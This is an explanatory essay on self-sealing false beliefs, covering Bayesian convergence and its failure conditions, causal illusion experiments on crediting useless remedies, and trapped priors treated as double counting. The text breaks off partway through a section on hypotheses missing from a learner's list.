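# Self-sealing false beliefs: how learning agents draw wrong lessons from feedback, why those lessons last, and what corrects them

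## What is a self-sealing belief, and when should experience correct a false one?

People learn much of what they know from what happens after they act, and some of it is false. Suppose someone with a cold takes a herbal remedy that does nothing and feels better within ten days, as nearly everyone with a cold does. She concludes that the remedy works. She then takes it for every cold, recovers each time, and becomes more confident in it. Because she believes in the remedy, she always takes it, so she never finds out how a cold would go without it.

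Doctors can end up in the same position. In *The Depth Psychologies*, the psychiatrist Eliot Slater pointed out that many mental disorders tend to clear up on their own, so some patients will recover under any system of treatment, or under none. He thought this was why dynamic psychiatry had one gifted healer after another while its theory barely advanced.

A self-sealing belief is a false belief that affects the believer's actions, attention or interpretation in a way that keeps evidence from correcting it. There are three grades, which can be illustrated by a woman who wrongly believes that a remedy cures her colds. A belief is *persistent* when the believer never encounters contrary evidence, as when the woman treats every cold and so never sees how an untreated one goes. It is *resistant* when the believer encounters the evidence but discounts it, as when she forgets the remedy on holiday,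 recovers anyway, and credits the sea air. It is *self-reinforcing* when the believer takes contrary evidence as support, as when a cold lasts three weeks despite the remedy and she decides that without it she would have had pneumonia.

### Where the word comes from

The physicist Oppenheimer (1948) made an early use of "self-sealing" in this sense in *Physics in the Contemporary World*, a lecture he gave in 1947. He complained that some of Freud's followers were building a "self-sealing system", one that discounts adverse evidence almost automatically, and added that some of his listeners might think the same of the recent followers of Marx. He thought the point of science was to invite the detection of error.

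Linda Riebel of Saybrook University retells a story from early psychoanalysis that fits the complaint well. An analyst told Alfred Adler that he had found the Oedipus complex in dogs, because his puppy liked to sleep with its mother. Adler learned that the mother's basket was bigger than the father's and suggested swapping them. The puppy again climbed into the bigger basket, which now held its father. The analyst said the puppy had reached the next stage of sexual development and become homosexual.

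Informal logic also uses the term "self-sealing" to describe arguments. The University of Idaho's *Self-Sealing Arguments* (1999), a course handout, lists several ways to seal one. The arguer can dismiss every objection ad hoc, as conspiracy theorists do, treat the objection as a symptom of something wrong with the objector, or quietly redefine a key term until the claim cannot fail. According to the handout, this leaves the argument with no content. A true theory may also survive every test, but it implies tests that it could have failed.

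That objection doesn't apply to the cold remedy. "This remedy shortens colds" is a testable claim, and observing a dozen untreated colds would do much to test it. A belief can be self-sealing without being unfalsifiable, because the fault lies in how the believer gathers and reads evidence. Zarefsky (2014) offers a closer example in John Foster Dulles, the American Secretary of State, whose public statements tended to credit good outcomes to his own efforts and blame bad ones on factors beyond his control. Someone who explains outcomes this way can read any result as vindicating the policy.

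Self-fulfilling beliefs differ from self-sealing ones because they end up true. *Double Loop Learning (C. Argyris)*, a summary of the organisational theorist Chris Argyris's ideas, describes a manager who believes that his subordinates are passive and dependent. He rewards them for being so, and when he tests them with a challenge, they act dependently. If they really have become dependent, experience has nothing left to correct. The same summary describes a teacher who thinks her pupils are stupid and puts them in situations where they behave stupidly. Her case is less clear. Her prediction about their answers comes true, but her belief about their ability may still be false. If it is, that belief is self-sealing, and her self-fulfilling prediction keeps producing evidence for it.

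### How far one calm dog should move a frightened walker

We need a standard for how much someone should have learned from experience before we can say she has learned too little. The usual standard is Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability theory. An agent uses it to move from her *prior*, the probability she gives a hypothesis before taking in a piece of evidence, to her *posterior*, the probability she gives it afterwards. The update depends on the *likelihood*, which is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true.

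The rule is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A ratio of 1 means the evidence should not change how strongly an agent believes the hypothesis.

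Suppose a walker is 90% sure that a neighbour's dog is dangerous, so her prior odds are 0.9 / 0.1, or 9 to 1. A dangerous dog is calm at half of meetings, and a harmless one at 95%. A calm meeting therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.5 / 0.95, or about 0.53. After one calm meeting, her odds fall from 9 to about 4.7, which is a probability of about 83%. The change should be small, since dangerous dogs are often calm too, but each further calm meeting multiplies her odds by the same ratio. She should be at 71% after two calm meetings, 41% after four, and just under 1.5% after ten.

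In this example, a lunge counts for more than a calm meeting. A dangerous dog lunges at half of all meetings and a harmless one at 5%, so one lunge multiplies the odds that the dog is dangerous by 10. It takes between three and four calm meetings to cancel that. A person who stays nervous for a while after a single scare may be weighing the evidence correctly.

The same arithmetic shows how a self-sealing belief differs from a merely stubborn one. If the walker starts out 99.9% sure, ten calm meetings leave her at 62%, and an observer might well call her stubborn. Twenty leave her at about 0.3%. Each meeting moved her odds by the same factor as it would have moved anyone's, and she took longer to change her mind only because she started out more certain. Holding a self-sealing belief interferes with the evidence, so more time and more meetings with dogs may not correct it.

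### When a learner converges on the truth

Bayesians have a well-known result that learners like this *converge*. As evidence accumulates, the probability of each false hypothesis very probably approaches 0 and that of the true one approaches 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* describes priors as being "washed out". Two people who start with very different beliefs end up with similar ones because the evidence outweighs their priors.

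Suppose the dog is harmless and the walker meets it twenty times. It lunges once and is calm the other nineteen times, which is about what we would expect from a harmless dog. The lunge multiplies the odds on "dangerous" by 10, but the nineteen calm meetings divide them by nearly 200,000, so overall the odds fall by a factor of almost 20,000. If the dog were dangerous and lunged at ten of the twenty meetings, the odds would rise by a factor of more than sixteen million. Individual meetings can mislead, but the run as a whole favours the true hypothesis because that hypothesis predicts the frequencies correctly.

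The result holds only under conditions:

1. The truth has a prior above zero.
2. The agent reads the evidence with the correct likelihoods.
3. She counts each piece of evidence once.
4. Informative evidence keeps arriving, whatever she does.

Each way of sealing a belief breaks at least one of them.

Evidence cannot raise a prior of zero, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. Few people consciously rule out the truth, but many never think of it, which has much the same effect. Statisticians call a set of hypotheses that omits the truth a misspecified model, and an agent who has one can only settle on the false hypothesis that best fits the evidence. A learner can add new hypotheses as they occur to her, but this is harder to do safely than it sounds. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (Sterkenburg and de Heide, 2022) shows that one worked-out proposal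 for doing so loses the classical guarantee of convergence.

When the possibilities form a continuum, as with the bias of a coin, the agent may give every exact value zero probability, so it needs to put some weight on every neighbourhood of the truth. In *Bayesian Orgulity*, Belot (2013) reviews results on this condition that the statistician David Freedman proved in 1963. Weight around the truth is enough for the agent to converge on it if the process has finitely many possible outcomes, like a coin or a die, but not if it has infinitely many. In the infinite case, Freedman showed that one can build a prior that puts weight all around the true hypothesis yet leads the agent, on ordinary data, to grow ever surer of a particular false one.

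Wrong likelihoods distort beliefs in more familiar ways. Say the walker decides that the dog was calm only because it was on a lead, and that a dangerous dog on a lead would be calm 90% of the time. If she is right, she should discount what she saw. If she is wrong, ten calm meetings that should have lowered her belief that the dog is dangerous to 1.5% leave it at 84%, and the belief is resistant. Now suppose that her fear makes the dog's stillness look like stalking, so she treats each calm meeting as 1.1 times as probable from a dangerous dog as from a safe one. Ten calm meetings then raise her belief to 96%. This is the self-reinforcing grade, which includes the writer Scott Alexander's "trapped prior".

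The woman with the cold remedy can make the same kind of mistake. Recovery is about as probable whether the remedy works or not, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. But if she thinks only half of her colds would have cleared up without the remedy, she will treat every recovery as having a ratio of 2. If she starts out 20% confident that the remedy works, five recoveries will raise her confidence to 89%.

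Double counting is harder to spot in one's own thinking than in a laboratory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an HIV test that comes out positive for 99% of infected people and 5% of uninfected people. If one person in a thousand in a patient's group has the virus, a positive result raises the patient's probability of infection to only about 2%. A doctor who filed two copies of that result and treated them as independent tests would arrive at 28%. A frightened walker may make the same mistake without noticing, if she lets her fear decide how the dog looked and then counts the dog's look as another reason for fear, because her prior then enters the calculation twice.

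Correcting a false belief also depends on the supply of evidence. A walker who crosses the road whenever she sees the dog never meets it, so she stays at 90% for good. Even plentiful evidence can be useless if it fits every possibility equally well. In Belot's example, someone tosses a coin out of the listener's sight and calls out the results. The listener has to work out which way the coin is biased and whether it is a nickel, a dime or a quarter. A million tosses will settle the bias but give her no evidence about the denomination. Similarly, the remedy-taker's treated recoveries fit "the remedy works" and "colds pass" equally well, and thirty winters of them would not distinguish the two.

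The walker who crosses the road has updated her belief correctly on everything she has seen. Her belief persists because she keeps crossing, so telling her to reason more carefully about her evidence would not help.

### Belot's objection

The convergence theorem establishes only that the agent herself assigns probability 1 to eventually reaching the truth. Someone who starts out certain that a coin lands heads a third of the time is also certain that she will end up with the truth, but she will do so only if the coin does land heads a third of the time. More generally, as Zaffora Blando points out in *Pride and Probability*, there is no external guarantee that convergence will happen.

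One response is to require convergence on the truth rather than assume it will happen. *The Problem of the Priors, or Posteriors?* (2025) traces this idea to 1963, when Freedman and the philosopher Rudolf Carnap each proposed a norm requiring an agent's posteriors to converge on the truth in a certain way. Under such a norm, a prior that would lock the agent into error is a bad prior, even if it is coherent.

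Belot thinks the problem affects even agents who are not dogmatic at all. In his example, an agent sees an endless string of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time, and has to judge whether the whole string is periodic, meaning that it repeats the same block forever. Any finite stretch is compatible with either answer. Belot calls the agent open-minded if, whatever digits she has seen so far, some further digits would leave her at least 50% confident that the string is periodic, and others would leave her less than 50% confident.

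An adversary can keep her from ever settling on an answer. He shows her digits from a periodic string until she thinks "periodic" at least as likely as not, then digits from a non-periodic one until she changes her mind, and keeps switching forever. Belot proves that strings which defeat an open-minded agent in this way are typical in a topological sense. Yet she assigns probability zero to the whole set of strings on which she fails. Bayesians, Belot writes, are "forbidden to think that there is any chance" of being fooled in the long run. He calls this orgulity, an old term for pride.

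The topological sense of "typical" is a strange guide to what one should expect. Zaffora Blando mentions that a fair coin will, with probability 1, produce a string in which 1s make up half of the digits in the long run, yet such strings count as topologically rare. She also shows that success is typical in both the topological and the probabilistic sense for several natural classes of problem, those where finite data come close enough to fixing the answer. *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth* (Huttegger 2022) likewise attributes the difficulty to infinite hypotheses that finite evidence can never approximate. Whether a dog bites and whether a remedy shortens colds are not hypotheses of that sort, so Belot's hard cases are mostly irrelevant to beliefs like these.

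Belot's complaint about certainty still matters, as the attempts to answer it show. Some philosophers, including Adam Elga, relax an axiom about how probabilities add up over infinitely many events, which lets an agent admit some chance that she will fail. In *Deceptive Credences*, Gong, Kadane and colleagues (2020) reply that this admission may make no practical difference. The agent may still grow certain of a falsehood. That certainty is "introspectively indistinguishable" from certainty of a truth, and she will make the same decisions either way. The walker on the far pavement and the woman with her remedy are in the same position, although their cases don't involve infinite strings. Neither can tell from how sure she feels whether the conditions for learning hold, so each has to examine how her evidence reached her and ask whether it would have looked different had she been wrong.

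## How does an agent come to credit or blame the wrong cause?

The woman with the cold remedy also slept late, drank tea, missed two days of work and let a week go by before she recovered. She knew the cold was over, but not which of these things, if any, had ended it.

Computer scientists call this the credit assignment problem. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, described it in 1961 with the example of a program that plays chess or checkers. The program makes many decisions before it wins or loses, and then has to work out which of them deserve the credit or blame. Misattribution means assigning an outcome to something that did not cause it.

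In *When is a causal illusion an illusion?*, Gomes-Ng, Cowie and Elliffe (2024) list the usual cues learners use to identify a cause: it comes before its effect, the two tend to occur together, and they occur close together in time and space. A coincidence can fit all of these cues. If the woman takes the remedy only once a cold gets bad, she will usually take it shortly before the cold would have started to improve anyway.

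### Skinner's pigeons

In 1948 the psychologist B. F. Skinner reported an experiment in which he put hungry pigeons, one at a time, in a cage where a hopper offered food at regular intervals whatever the bird did. Six of the eight birds developed a distinct routine. One turned anticlockwise two or three times between feedings, another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage, and two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums. Skinner thought that each bird had happened to be doing something when food arrived, so it did that more often and was then more likely to be doing it when food next came. He called this a sort of superstition. When he stopped giving one bird food in the cage, it repeated its routine more than 10,000 times before stopping.

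John Staddon and Virginia Simmelhag repeated the experiment in 1971 and recorded each bird's behaviour more closely, second by second. Just after a feeding, the birds turned and paced in ways that differed from bird to bird. As the next feeding approached, nearly all of them pecked. If accidental pairing with food had selected the behaviour, different birds should have developed different habits just before the food came. Early in training, the birds mostly had their heads in the food opening when the food arrived. Accidental pairing should have strengthened that behaviour, but pecking replaced it.

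Pigeons peck when they expect food. On this reading, the birds had correctly learned when food was coming, and we need not suppose that any of them credited its own turning for the food. Experiments on people are better evidence of misattribution, because experimenters can ask people what they think caused the outcome.

### Four kinds of case

To mark someone's answer wrong, an experimenter needs to know the right one. The usual method is to sort every case by whether the supposed cause was present and whether the outcome occurred. Matute, Blanco and colleagues (2015), in *Illusions of causality*, give this example of 200 patients, half of whom took a pill:

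| | Recovered | Did not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Took the pill | 80 (*a*) | 20 (*b*) |
| Did not take it | 80 (*c*) | 20 (*d*) |

The *contingency*, written Δp, is the probability of the outcome when the supposed cause is present minus its probability when the cause is absent:

Δp = a / (a + b) − c / (c + d)

Here Δp is 80/100 − 80/100 = 0, so the table gives no reason to think the pill does anything, even though 80 people took it, got better, and could sincerely recommend it. If only 50 of the untreated patients had recovered, Δp would be 0.3, and the pill would seem to help. If 90 had recovered, Δp would be −0.1, and the pill would seem to do harm.

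The woman who treats every cold has no untreated colds to count in the bottom row, so her c / (c + d) is 0/0, which is undefined. If she guesses one half instead, and all her treated colds clear up, the remedy seems to have a Δp of 0.5.

Δp can mislead when something else differs between the rows. A pill that works may have a Δp of 0 if the people who take it are sicker to begin with. This doesn't matter much in the laboratory, because the experimenter decides who recovers and can make recovery independent of the drug.

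### Crediting a useless drug

In the standard experiment, the participant plays a doctor and sees the records of fictitious patients one at a time. Most experiments use 40 or 50 patients, but the number ranges from 20 to 100. Each record shows whether the patient took a drug and then whether they recovered. At the end, the participant rates the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The experimenter has set the same recovery rate with the drug as without it, so the correct rating is 0.

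People often believe that one event causes another when it doesn't, which psychologists call an *illusion of causality*. *Individual differences in the evolution of causal illusions* (García-Arch, Rodríguez-Ferreiro and Barberia, 2025) cites an earlier experiment in which the supposed cause had no effect on the outcome. The supposed cause was present in three quarters of the cases, and the outcome occurred in three quarters. Only 3% of participants gave the correct rating of 0, and 87% gave 50 or more.

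The rating scale probably exaggerates the illusion. On a scale from 0 to 100, the correct answer is 0, so every mistake raises the average, and a participant who answers at random seems to believe the drug works. *Unidirectional rating scales overestimate the illusory causation phenomenon* (2024) investigated this problem, and García-Arch and colleagues accept that such scales can inflate the illusion compared with scales that also let people say the drug does harm. A comparison between two groups who use the same scale is therefore more informative than an average above zero.

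In such comparisons, people give a useless drug more credit when recovery is common, for example when 75% of patients recover rather than 25%, and when most patients take the drug. Both findings are well replicated. The effect is strongest when treatment and recovery are both common, which is when they coincide most often. Matute and colleagues think this helps explain why alternative medicine is popular for back pain, which often goes away by itself, and rare for conditions that seldom do.

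One explanation is that people give too much weight to cases where treatment and recovery coincide. Researchers usually find that treated recoveries (*a*) affect people's judgements most, followed by treated failures (*b*), untreated recoveries (*c*) and untreated failures (*d*). *Persistence of Causal Illusions After Extensive Training* (Barberia, Vadillo and Rodríguez-Ferreiro, 2019) describes a rule in which people compare the cases that seem to support the drug, *a* and *d*, with those that seem to count against it, *b* and *c*.

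Suppose the four types have weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1. With 27, 9, 9 and 3 patients in the cells, the evidence for the drug adds up to 4 × 27 + 1 × 3 = 111, and the evidence against it to 3 × 9 + 2 × 9 = 45. If only a quarter of the patients take the drug, the cells hold 9, 3, 27 and 9, and the totals are 45 for and 63 against. If three quarters take it but only a quarter recover, the totals are 45 for and 87 against. Δp is 0 in all three cases, but a person who used this rule would believe the drug worked only when both treatment and recovery were common.

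People also judge a treatment by what they expect to happen without it. Blanco and Matute (2019), in *Base-rate expectations modulate the causal illusion*, give the example of a new medicine after which three patients in ten recover. It looks useless if the disease is flu, because nearly everyone gets over flu, but impressive if the disease is cancer. They tested the idea with 65 internet users and a story about alien eggs, some of which hatched into mutants. One group first saw 20 untreated eggs, of which 14 produced mutants, and read that mutants were very common. Both groups then tested a useless chemical on 50 more eggs, where mutants appeared 70% of the time whether or not the chemical was used. The group that had seen the untreated eggs gave the chemical an average rating of 33, compared with 51 from the other group.

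### How acting on a belief feeds it

In many experiments, participants only watch. Outside the laboratory, people usually decide for themselves whether to take the remedy, and those who believe in it take it more often. The supposed cause is then present more often, which is one of the conditions under which people overrate it.

Yarritu and Matute (2015), in *Previous knowledge can induce an illusion of causality through actively biasing behavior*, tested whether an expectation can change what people do and, through that, what they conclude. They told half of their participants that eight out of ten earlier patients had recovered with a medicine, and the other half that eight out of ten had recovered without it. When participants could choose whom to treat, this information affected how often they gave the medicine, which in turn affected how effective they judged it to be. In a second experiment,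 the researchers fixed how often patients received the medicine. The frequency of treatment still affected the judgements, but the expectation did not. The expectation therefore seems to have influenced judgements in the first experiment by changing how often people gave the medicine, and so what evidence they saw.

A treatment's lack of side effects, like a belief, can start the loop. In *The Lack of Side Effects of an Ineffective Treatment* (Blanco, Barberia and Matute, 2014), 74 psychology students treated 50 fictitious patients, 35 of whom would recover with or without the drug. Some students were warned that the drug would give every patient a severe and permanent rash. They gave it to fewer than half of their patients, while the other students gave it to more than half and rated it higher. Once the researchers allowed for how often each student had used the drug, the warning made no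 detectable difference to the ratings. A useless remedy is therefore more likely to get credit if it is harmless, because people take it freely and seldom see what happens without it.

Matute and colleagues describe an experiment that tested whether people overrate a treatment because they like to take credit for cures. It paired each participant playing a doctor with an observer who watched the same sequence of treatments and recoveries, and both groups developed similar illusions that the treatment worked. In a follow-up, some participants had a large supply of the drug and others a small one, and the amount of treatment affected judgements more than personal involvement did. Depressed people are often better at recognising that they have no control over an outcome, and the same review suggests this may be partly because they act less and so see more of what happens when they do nothing.

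Frequent treatment also leaves even a careful reasoner with worse evidence. Suppose 70% of patients recover with or without a drug, and a doctor gives it to 45 out of 50. There is a 16% chance that no more than two of the five untreated patients will recover, and a recovery rate that low (40% or less) would make the drug look very useful. Had she left 25 patients untreated, the chance of such a low rate would have been about 0.2%. Chance can also make the drug look harmful, but then she has a reason to stop using it, and she will soon see more untreated patients. If the drug looks useful, she has a reason to treat everyone, which would leave her with no new untreated patients for comparison.

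Participants told to withhold the drug about half the time tend to judge it accurately. An anxious person who takes a precaution every time has the same problem as the doctor, because they credit the precaution whenever the feared event doesn't happen.

### Whether more patients would help

A popular model of learning implies that the illusion should fade with experience. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed it in 1972 to explain how animals learn to associate events. Each time a cue is present, the strength of its association with the outcome changes by

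ΔV = α × β × (λ − ΣV)

where α and β are learning rates, λ is 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if it doesn't, and ΣV is the combined strength of all the cues present, which is how strongly the learner expected the outcome. Learning is therefore driven by surprise. The model also includes a background cue, which stands for everything that is there on every occasion, and which competes with the drug for credit.

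With the learning rates that Barberia and colleagues used, when the first treated patient happens to recover, the drug gains 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 in strength, twice the background's gain of 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. When untreated patients recover, only the background gains strength. It slowly comes to predict the recoveries by itself, and the drug's strength falls towards zero. On this account, an illusion of causality is a stage in people's learning that ends once they have seen enough patients.

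Barberia and colleagues tested this on 150 psychology students, using a drug that did nothing and a 75% recovery rate. Half the students rated the drug after 48 patients and the other half after 288. The average ratings were about the same, and the data favoured "no difference" over "some difference" by about five to one. Students who rated the drug after 288 patients gave it an average of 55.

These students came to expect untreated patients to recover, but they still credited the drug. Before seeing each result, they predicted whether the patient would recover. During the first 48 patients, the group that gave early ratings predicted recovery for 50% of the untreated ones. During the last 48, the group that gave a single late rating predicted it for 73%, which is close to the true rate. Yet when asked how many of 100 new patients would recover, that second group gave average answers of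 72 with the drug and 58 without it.

Answering questions repeatedly helped the students more than seeing additional patients did. Those who gave a rating after 48 patients went on to see the other 240, answering the same questions after every 48. By the end they rated the drug at 44, against 55 for those who had answered only once. The evidence for that difference is modest, but it is plausible because the questions required students to estimate recovery without the drug, which they might otherwise have neglected.

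García-Arch and colleagues looked again at the students who had answered repeatedly and found two groups that the average had not shown. About 59% had kept a stable illusion, while the ratings of the other 41% had fallen. They then ran a new study on a representative UK sample of 300 people, with three rounds of 48 patients. In that study, 77% kept the illusion and 23% adjusted. Both groups gave similar estimates of recovery with the drug, but the people who kept the illusion estimated recovery without the drug about 19 points lower.

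In a fourth round, the participants could decide whom to treat. Those who had kept the illusion gave the drug to 71% of their patients, compared with 40% for those who had adjusted, so they saw fewer untreated patients even though they needed that evidence more. Some of them may only have been slow learners. A larger proportion of people adjusted in the original experiment, which had twice as many rounds, and García-Arch and colleagues say that longer training might have led more people to adjust.

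### When a wrong lesson blocks a right one

A false belief about one cause can also affect what someone learns about another. Yarritu, Matute and Luque (2015), in *The dark side of cognitive illusions*, showed this with 147 students and two medicines. In the first phase, each student saw 100 patients, and the recovery rate was 70% with or without Medicine A. One group saw 80% of the patients take it, and the other saw 20% take it. As earlier research would predict, the first group rated the useless medicine higher, at 65 compared with 48.

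The second phase was identical for all the students. Half of another 100 patients took Medicine A together with a new one, Medicine B, and the rest took nothing. Of the patients who took both, 90% recovered, compared with 70% of the others. Since A does nothing, B caused all of the improvement. The students who had developed the stronger illusion about A rated B 67 on average, and the other group rated it 74.

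Psychologists have known since the 1960s that animals and people learn less about a new cause if it always appears alongside one that already seems to explain the outcome, an effect called *blocking*. Blocking is sensible when the older belief is true. If A really cured people, a doctor should be slow to credit B with cures that A could have produced. The students reasoned sensibly from a false belief, and the second phase could not expose the mistake because A and B never appeared apart.

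This is the clearest laboratory case of a wrong lesson getting in the way of a right one, but the effect was small and only just statistically significant. It is also unclear which group rated B less accurately. Yarritu and colleagues say that the stronger illusion may have lowered one group's opinion of B, the weaker one may have raised the other's, or both. The correct rating depends on what "effective" means. Δp for the two medicines together was 0.2, which corresponds to a rating of 20. A rating of 67 is also defensible, because 30% of patients would have stayed ill without treatment and the treatment cured two thirds of them. By that standard, the group with the stronger illusion got B about right. The experiment shows that a false belief about A changed what people learned about B. A group who had never seen A would help to show whether that belief made them less accurate.

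There is some evidence that the same thing happens in professional life. Yarritu and colleagues cite work from 1969 by the psychologists Loren and Jean Chapman on projective tests, in which a clinician interprets what a patient sees in an ambiguous picture. Believing in illusory links between answers and symptoms could keep psychologists from noticing the signs that were valid. The Chapmans did not create these beliefs experimentally, so we cannot tell from their study how the beliefs interfered.

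### Certainty from recent success

Louis Marti of the University of California, Berkeley, and his colleagues studied what makes people feel that they no longer need to look for better evidence about a belief. As Live Science reported in 2018, they ran three experiments, each with more than 500 online participants. People saw coloured shapes and said whether each one was a "daxxy", a made-up word for a shape with a particular colour, form and size. They found out after each guess whether they were right, and also said how certain they were that they knew what a daxxy was.

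The researchers could calculate how certain each person should have been, given the shapes that person had seen. But people's actual certainty depended mainly on how they had done on their last few guesses. For example, Marti said that someone who gets the first 19 guesses wrong and the next five right will probably claim to be certain.

Recent guesses deserve some extra weight, since a person who has changed her mind about the rule shouldn't count the old rule's failures against the new one. But five correct guesses in a row are weaker evidence than they seem. A wrong rule that gives the right answer for 80% of shapes will get five in a row right about a third of the time, so the streak only roughly triples the odds favoring the true rule over that one. Celeste Kidd, another of the researchers, mentioned people who think the Earth is flat. The horizon looks flat to them every day, as their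 theory predicts, and this may be enough to stop them from looking further. The woman with the remedy has also had a run of successes, and each recovery could make her less curious about how an untreated cold would progress.

### When false alarms are cheap

A readiness to see causes that are not there may sometimes be worth having. Gomes-Ng and colleagues give the example of an animal that hears leaves rustle overhead. If it wrongly suspects a predator, it wastes a little effort, but if it wrongly ignores one, it may die. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *M* the cost of a miss and *F* the cost of a false alarm. Running is the better bet when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, or in other words when

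p > F / (F + M)

If missing a predator does a thousand times as much harm as a false alarm, an animal should run whenever the chance of a predator is above roughly one in a thousand, even if nearly all of its alarms are false.

This is a good argument for running, but it doesn't show that the animal should believe a predator is there. An animal that put the chance at 1% would run too. Similarly, a person can take a cheap, harmless pill because it might work, without believing it does. The argument may help explain why people are so quick to see causes, but it doesn't make their beliefs more accurate.

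Some apparent illusions of control may be only a habit of saying yes when asked whether one caused an event. Gomes-Ng and colleagues tested 371 students on a game in which they clicked on a circle and then gained points, lost points or saw no change. The students had to say whether their click had caused the event, as it had half of the time, or whether the event would have happened anyway. They were right about 80% of the time, but they leaned towards "I did it", especially after gaining points. This resembles the tendency to take credit for one's successes and deny responsibility for one's failures. Peter Killeen had earlier given pigeons a similar task. They were also right about 80% of the time, and they leaned more towards "I did it" when that answer earned a larger reward.

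So people can often tell what they caused and still claim too much. The students had no good reason to lean that way, because a correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 10, whichever answer they gave. A habit of saying yes also seems unlikely to explain all the results of the drug experiments, because Barberia's students made a mistake about frequencies: they underestimated how many untreated patients would recover. However, they may have based that estimate on their belief in the drug, and García-Arch and colleagues acknowledge that their own data cannot show whether the belief or the estimate came first.

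The argument also depends on counting every loss. A person who takes a harmless remedy may give too little credit to a drug that works, and she loses the chance to see how she would do without the remedy. If these losses raise *F*, the harm from a false alarm, from 1 to 200 while *M* stays at 1,000, the remedy is worth taking only if its chance of working is above 17%. *Reducing the causal illusion* also mentions benefits of the illusion, including protection from learned helplessness, the passivity that can follow when people find that nothing they do matters, and links with lower anxiety. These benefits may outweigh the losses during a cold, which will pass anyway, but not for someone with a treatable cancer, who needs to know which of her medicines is working.

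## Can a strong prior turn contrary evidence into support?

People who overrate a useless drug often see too few untreated patients. But someone who fears dogs can have plenty of good evidence and still become more frightened with each calm dog she meets. Alexander (2021), in *Trapped priors as a basic problem of rationality*, tried to explain how this could happen.

### How a calm dog becomes a frightening one

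Alexander starts from the idea that the brain mixes raw experience with context, such as memories and expectations, and that people are conscious only of the mixture. For example, if someone dyes a white wine red, many drinkers will say that it tastes like red wine, without noticing that the color has influenced what they taste.

It is usually sensible to judge new evidence in light of what one already knows. A Californian should probably believe a friend who reports seeing a coyote on the way to work and doubt one who reports a polar bear. But if he then sees tracks, fur and photographs, he should eventually accept that there is a bear.

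Alexander thinks this last step fails in a phobia. Suppose a woman who is terrified of dogs spends an hour locked in a room with a Rottweiler, which sits there wagging its tail. The raw experience is mild, but her expectation of terror is so strong that the mixture of the two is terrifying. Afterwards she remembers a terrifying hour with a dog. Her prior is trapped because that memory strengthens her expectation, which will make the next dog seem even more frightening.

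Two patients can leave that room with different beliefs. One says that the dog nearly attacked her, which is a false and self-sealing belief. The other says she knows the dog was harmless, but that she will panic and be miserable whenever she is near a dog, which is a self-fulfilling belief rather than a self-sealing one.

Alexander doesn't think emotion is essential. Someone with no feelings about polar bears could, in principle, become so sure there are none nearby that he dismisses every sighting as fake. But emotion makes the trap more likely, and here Alexander draws on a theory of anxiety from *Better safe than sorry* (Van den Bergh, Brosschot and colleagues, 2020). The brain constantly predicts its input and uses the errors to revise its model of the world. People who are very sensitive to threat take in little sensory detail, so the errors carry little weight and their expectations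 dominate what they experience. This helps them recognise threats quickly, but they revise their expectations poorly. Alexander describes this as the brain narrowing the channel for raw experience when the experience would be unbearable. Van den Bergh and colleagues, however, see it as a more basic way of handling anything that looks threatening, rather than a deliberate decision to avoid bad feelings.

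They cite evidence that anxious people are slower to lose a learned fear and more likely to fear a signal that has always been safe. This fits a narrow channel, but a narrow channel only slows learning. Suppose the woman expects a fear of 9 out of 10, the dog itself warrants a 1, and raw experience gets only 5% of the weight. Her fear will be 0.95 × 9 + 0.05 × 1 = 8.6, which is still horrible but slightly less than she expected. If she expects 8.6 next time, she will feel about 8.2, and if she keeps adjusting this way, her fear will be below 4 after twenty meetings.

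Alexander noticed this problem. He grants that under most reasonable ways of combining a prior with evidence, even a strong prior plus a little evidence of friendliness should leave the dog slightly less scary than expected. He says he doesn't know why this doesn't happen in real life and calls it a weakness of the model. He also doubts that any prior is trapped absolutely. It may be trapped only relative to the amount of evidence an ordinary person is likely to meet.

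### Counting the prior twice

Several readers objected that someone who follows Bayes' rule cannot be trapped like this. A prior affects a person's final belief but not the direction in which evidence moves it, so a calm meeting should roughly halve the odds of danger whether they started at 9 to 1 or 9 million to 1.

I think the objection is correct, and it also helps to locate the mistake.

 For a calm dog to raise her fear, the walker has to use her prior twice.

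One calm meeting should bring her odds down from 9 to 1 to about 4.7 to 1. But if she then treats that conclusion as new evidence, as if a second witness had watched the dog and reported odds of 4.7 to 1, she multiplies her original 9 by 4.7 and gets about 43 to 1, or 98%. A second calm meeting handled the same way takes her to 99.9%. Each calm meeting counted in the dog's favour, but she counted her prior twice each time, and that outweighed it.

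This mistake traps only people who are already quite afraid. It raises the walker's fear whenever a correct update would still have left her more than 50% sure. If she starts out 60% sure, one calm meeting should lower that to 44%. Double counting lowers it only to 54%, then to 42% after a second calm meeting and 22% after a third, so she learns too slowly at first but soon loses her fear.

Rabin and Schrag (1999), in *First Impressions Matter*, give an example from a classroom. A pupil writes an unclear exam answer, and the teacher, who believes he is able, gives him the benefit of the doubt. That is reasonable, but she makes a mistake if she later treats his good mark as further proof that he is able.

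The philosopher Karl Popper recalled telling Alfred Adler in 1919 about a child whose case didn't seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler explained it easily, without having seen the child, and said that his thousandfold experience made him sure. Popper replied that he supposed the experience was now thousand-and-one-fold. He suspected that Adler had interpreted each earlier case in light of the ones before it, then counted it as a new confirmation.

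Rounding can cause a similar error. Suppose a man remembers 100 dogs, 99 of them dangerous, and meets another that wags its tail. He correctly judges that this one is 95% likely to be dangerous, and sensibly keeps away. If he adds 0.95 of a dangerous dog to his tally, the proportion falls from 99% to 98.96%. If he counts the dog as dangerous, because that is how he treated it, the proportion rises to 100 out of 101, or 99.01%. The change is tiny, but it is in the wrong direction, and the proportion will keep rising for as long as he counts every dog this way.

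### When the truth is not on the list

One reader defended Alexander without appealing to double counting. Nobody can consider every hypothesis, so people work with a short list and add to it when every hypothesis on it predicts badly. A person with a phobia may not have "dogs are safe" on her list, at least not in the part of her mind that produces the fear.

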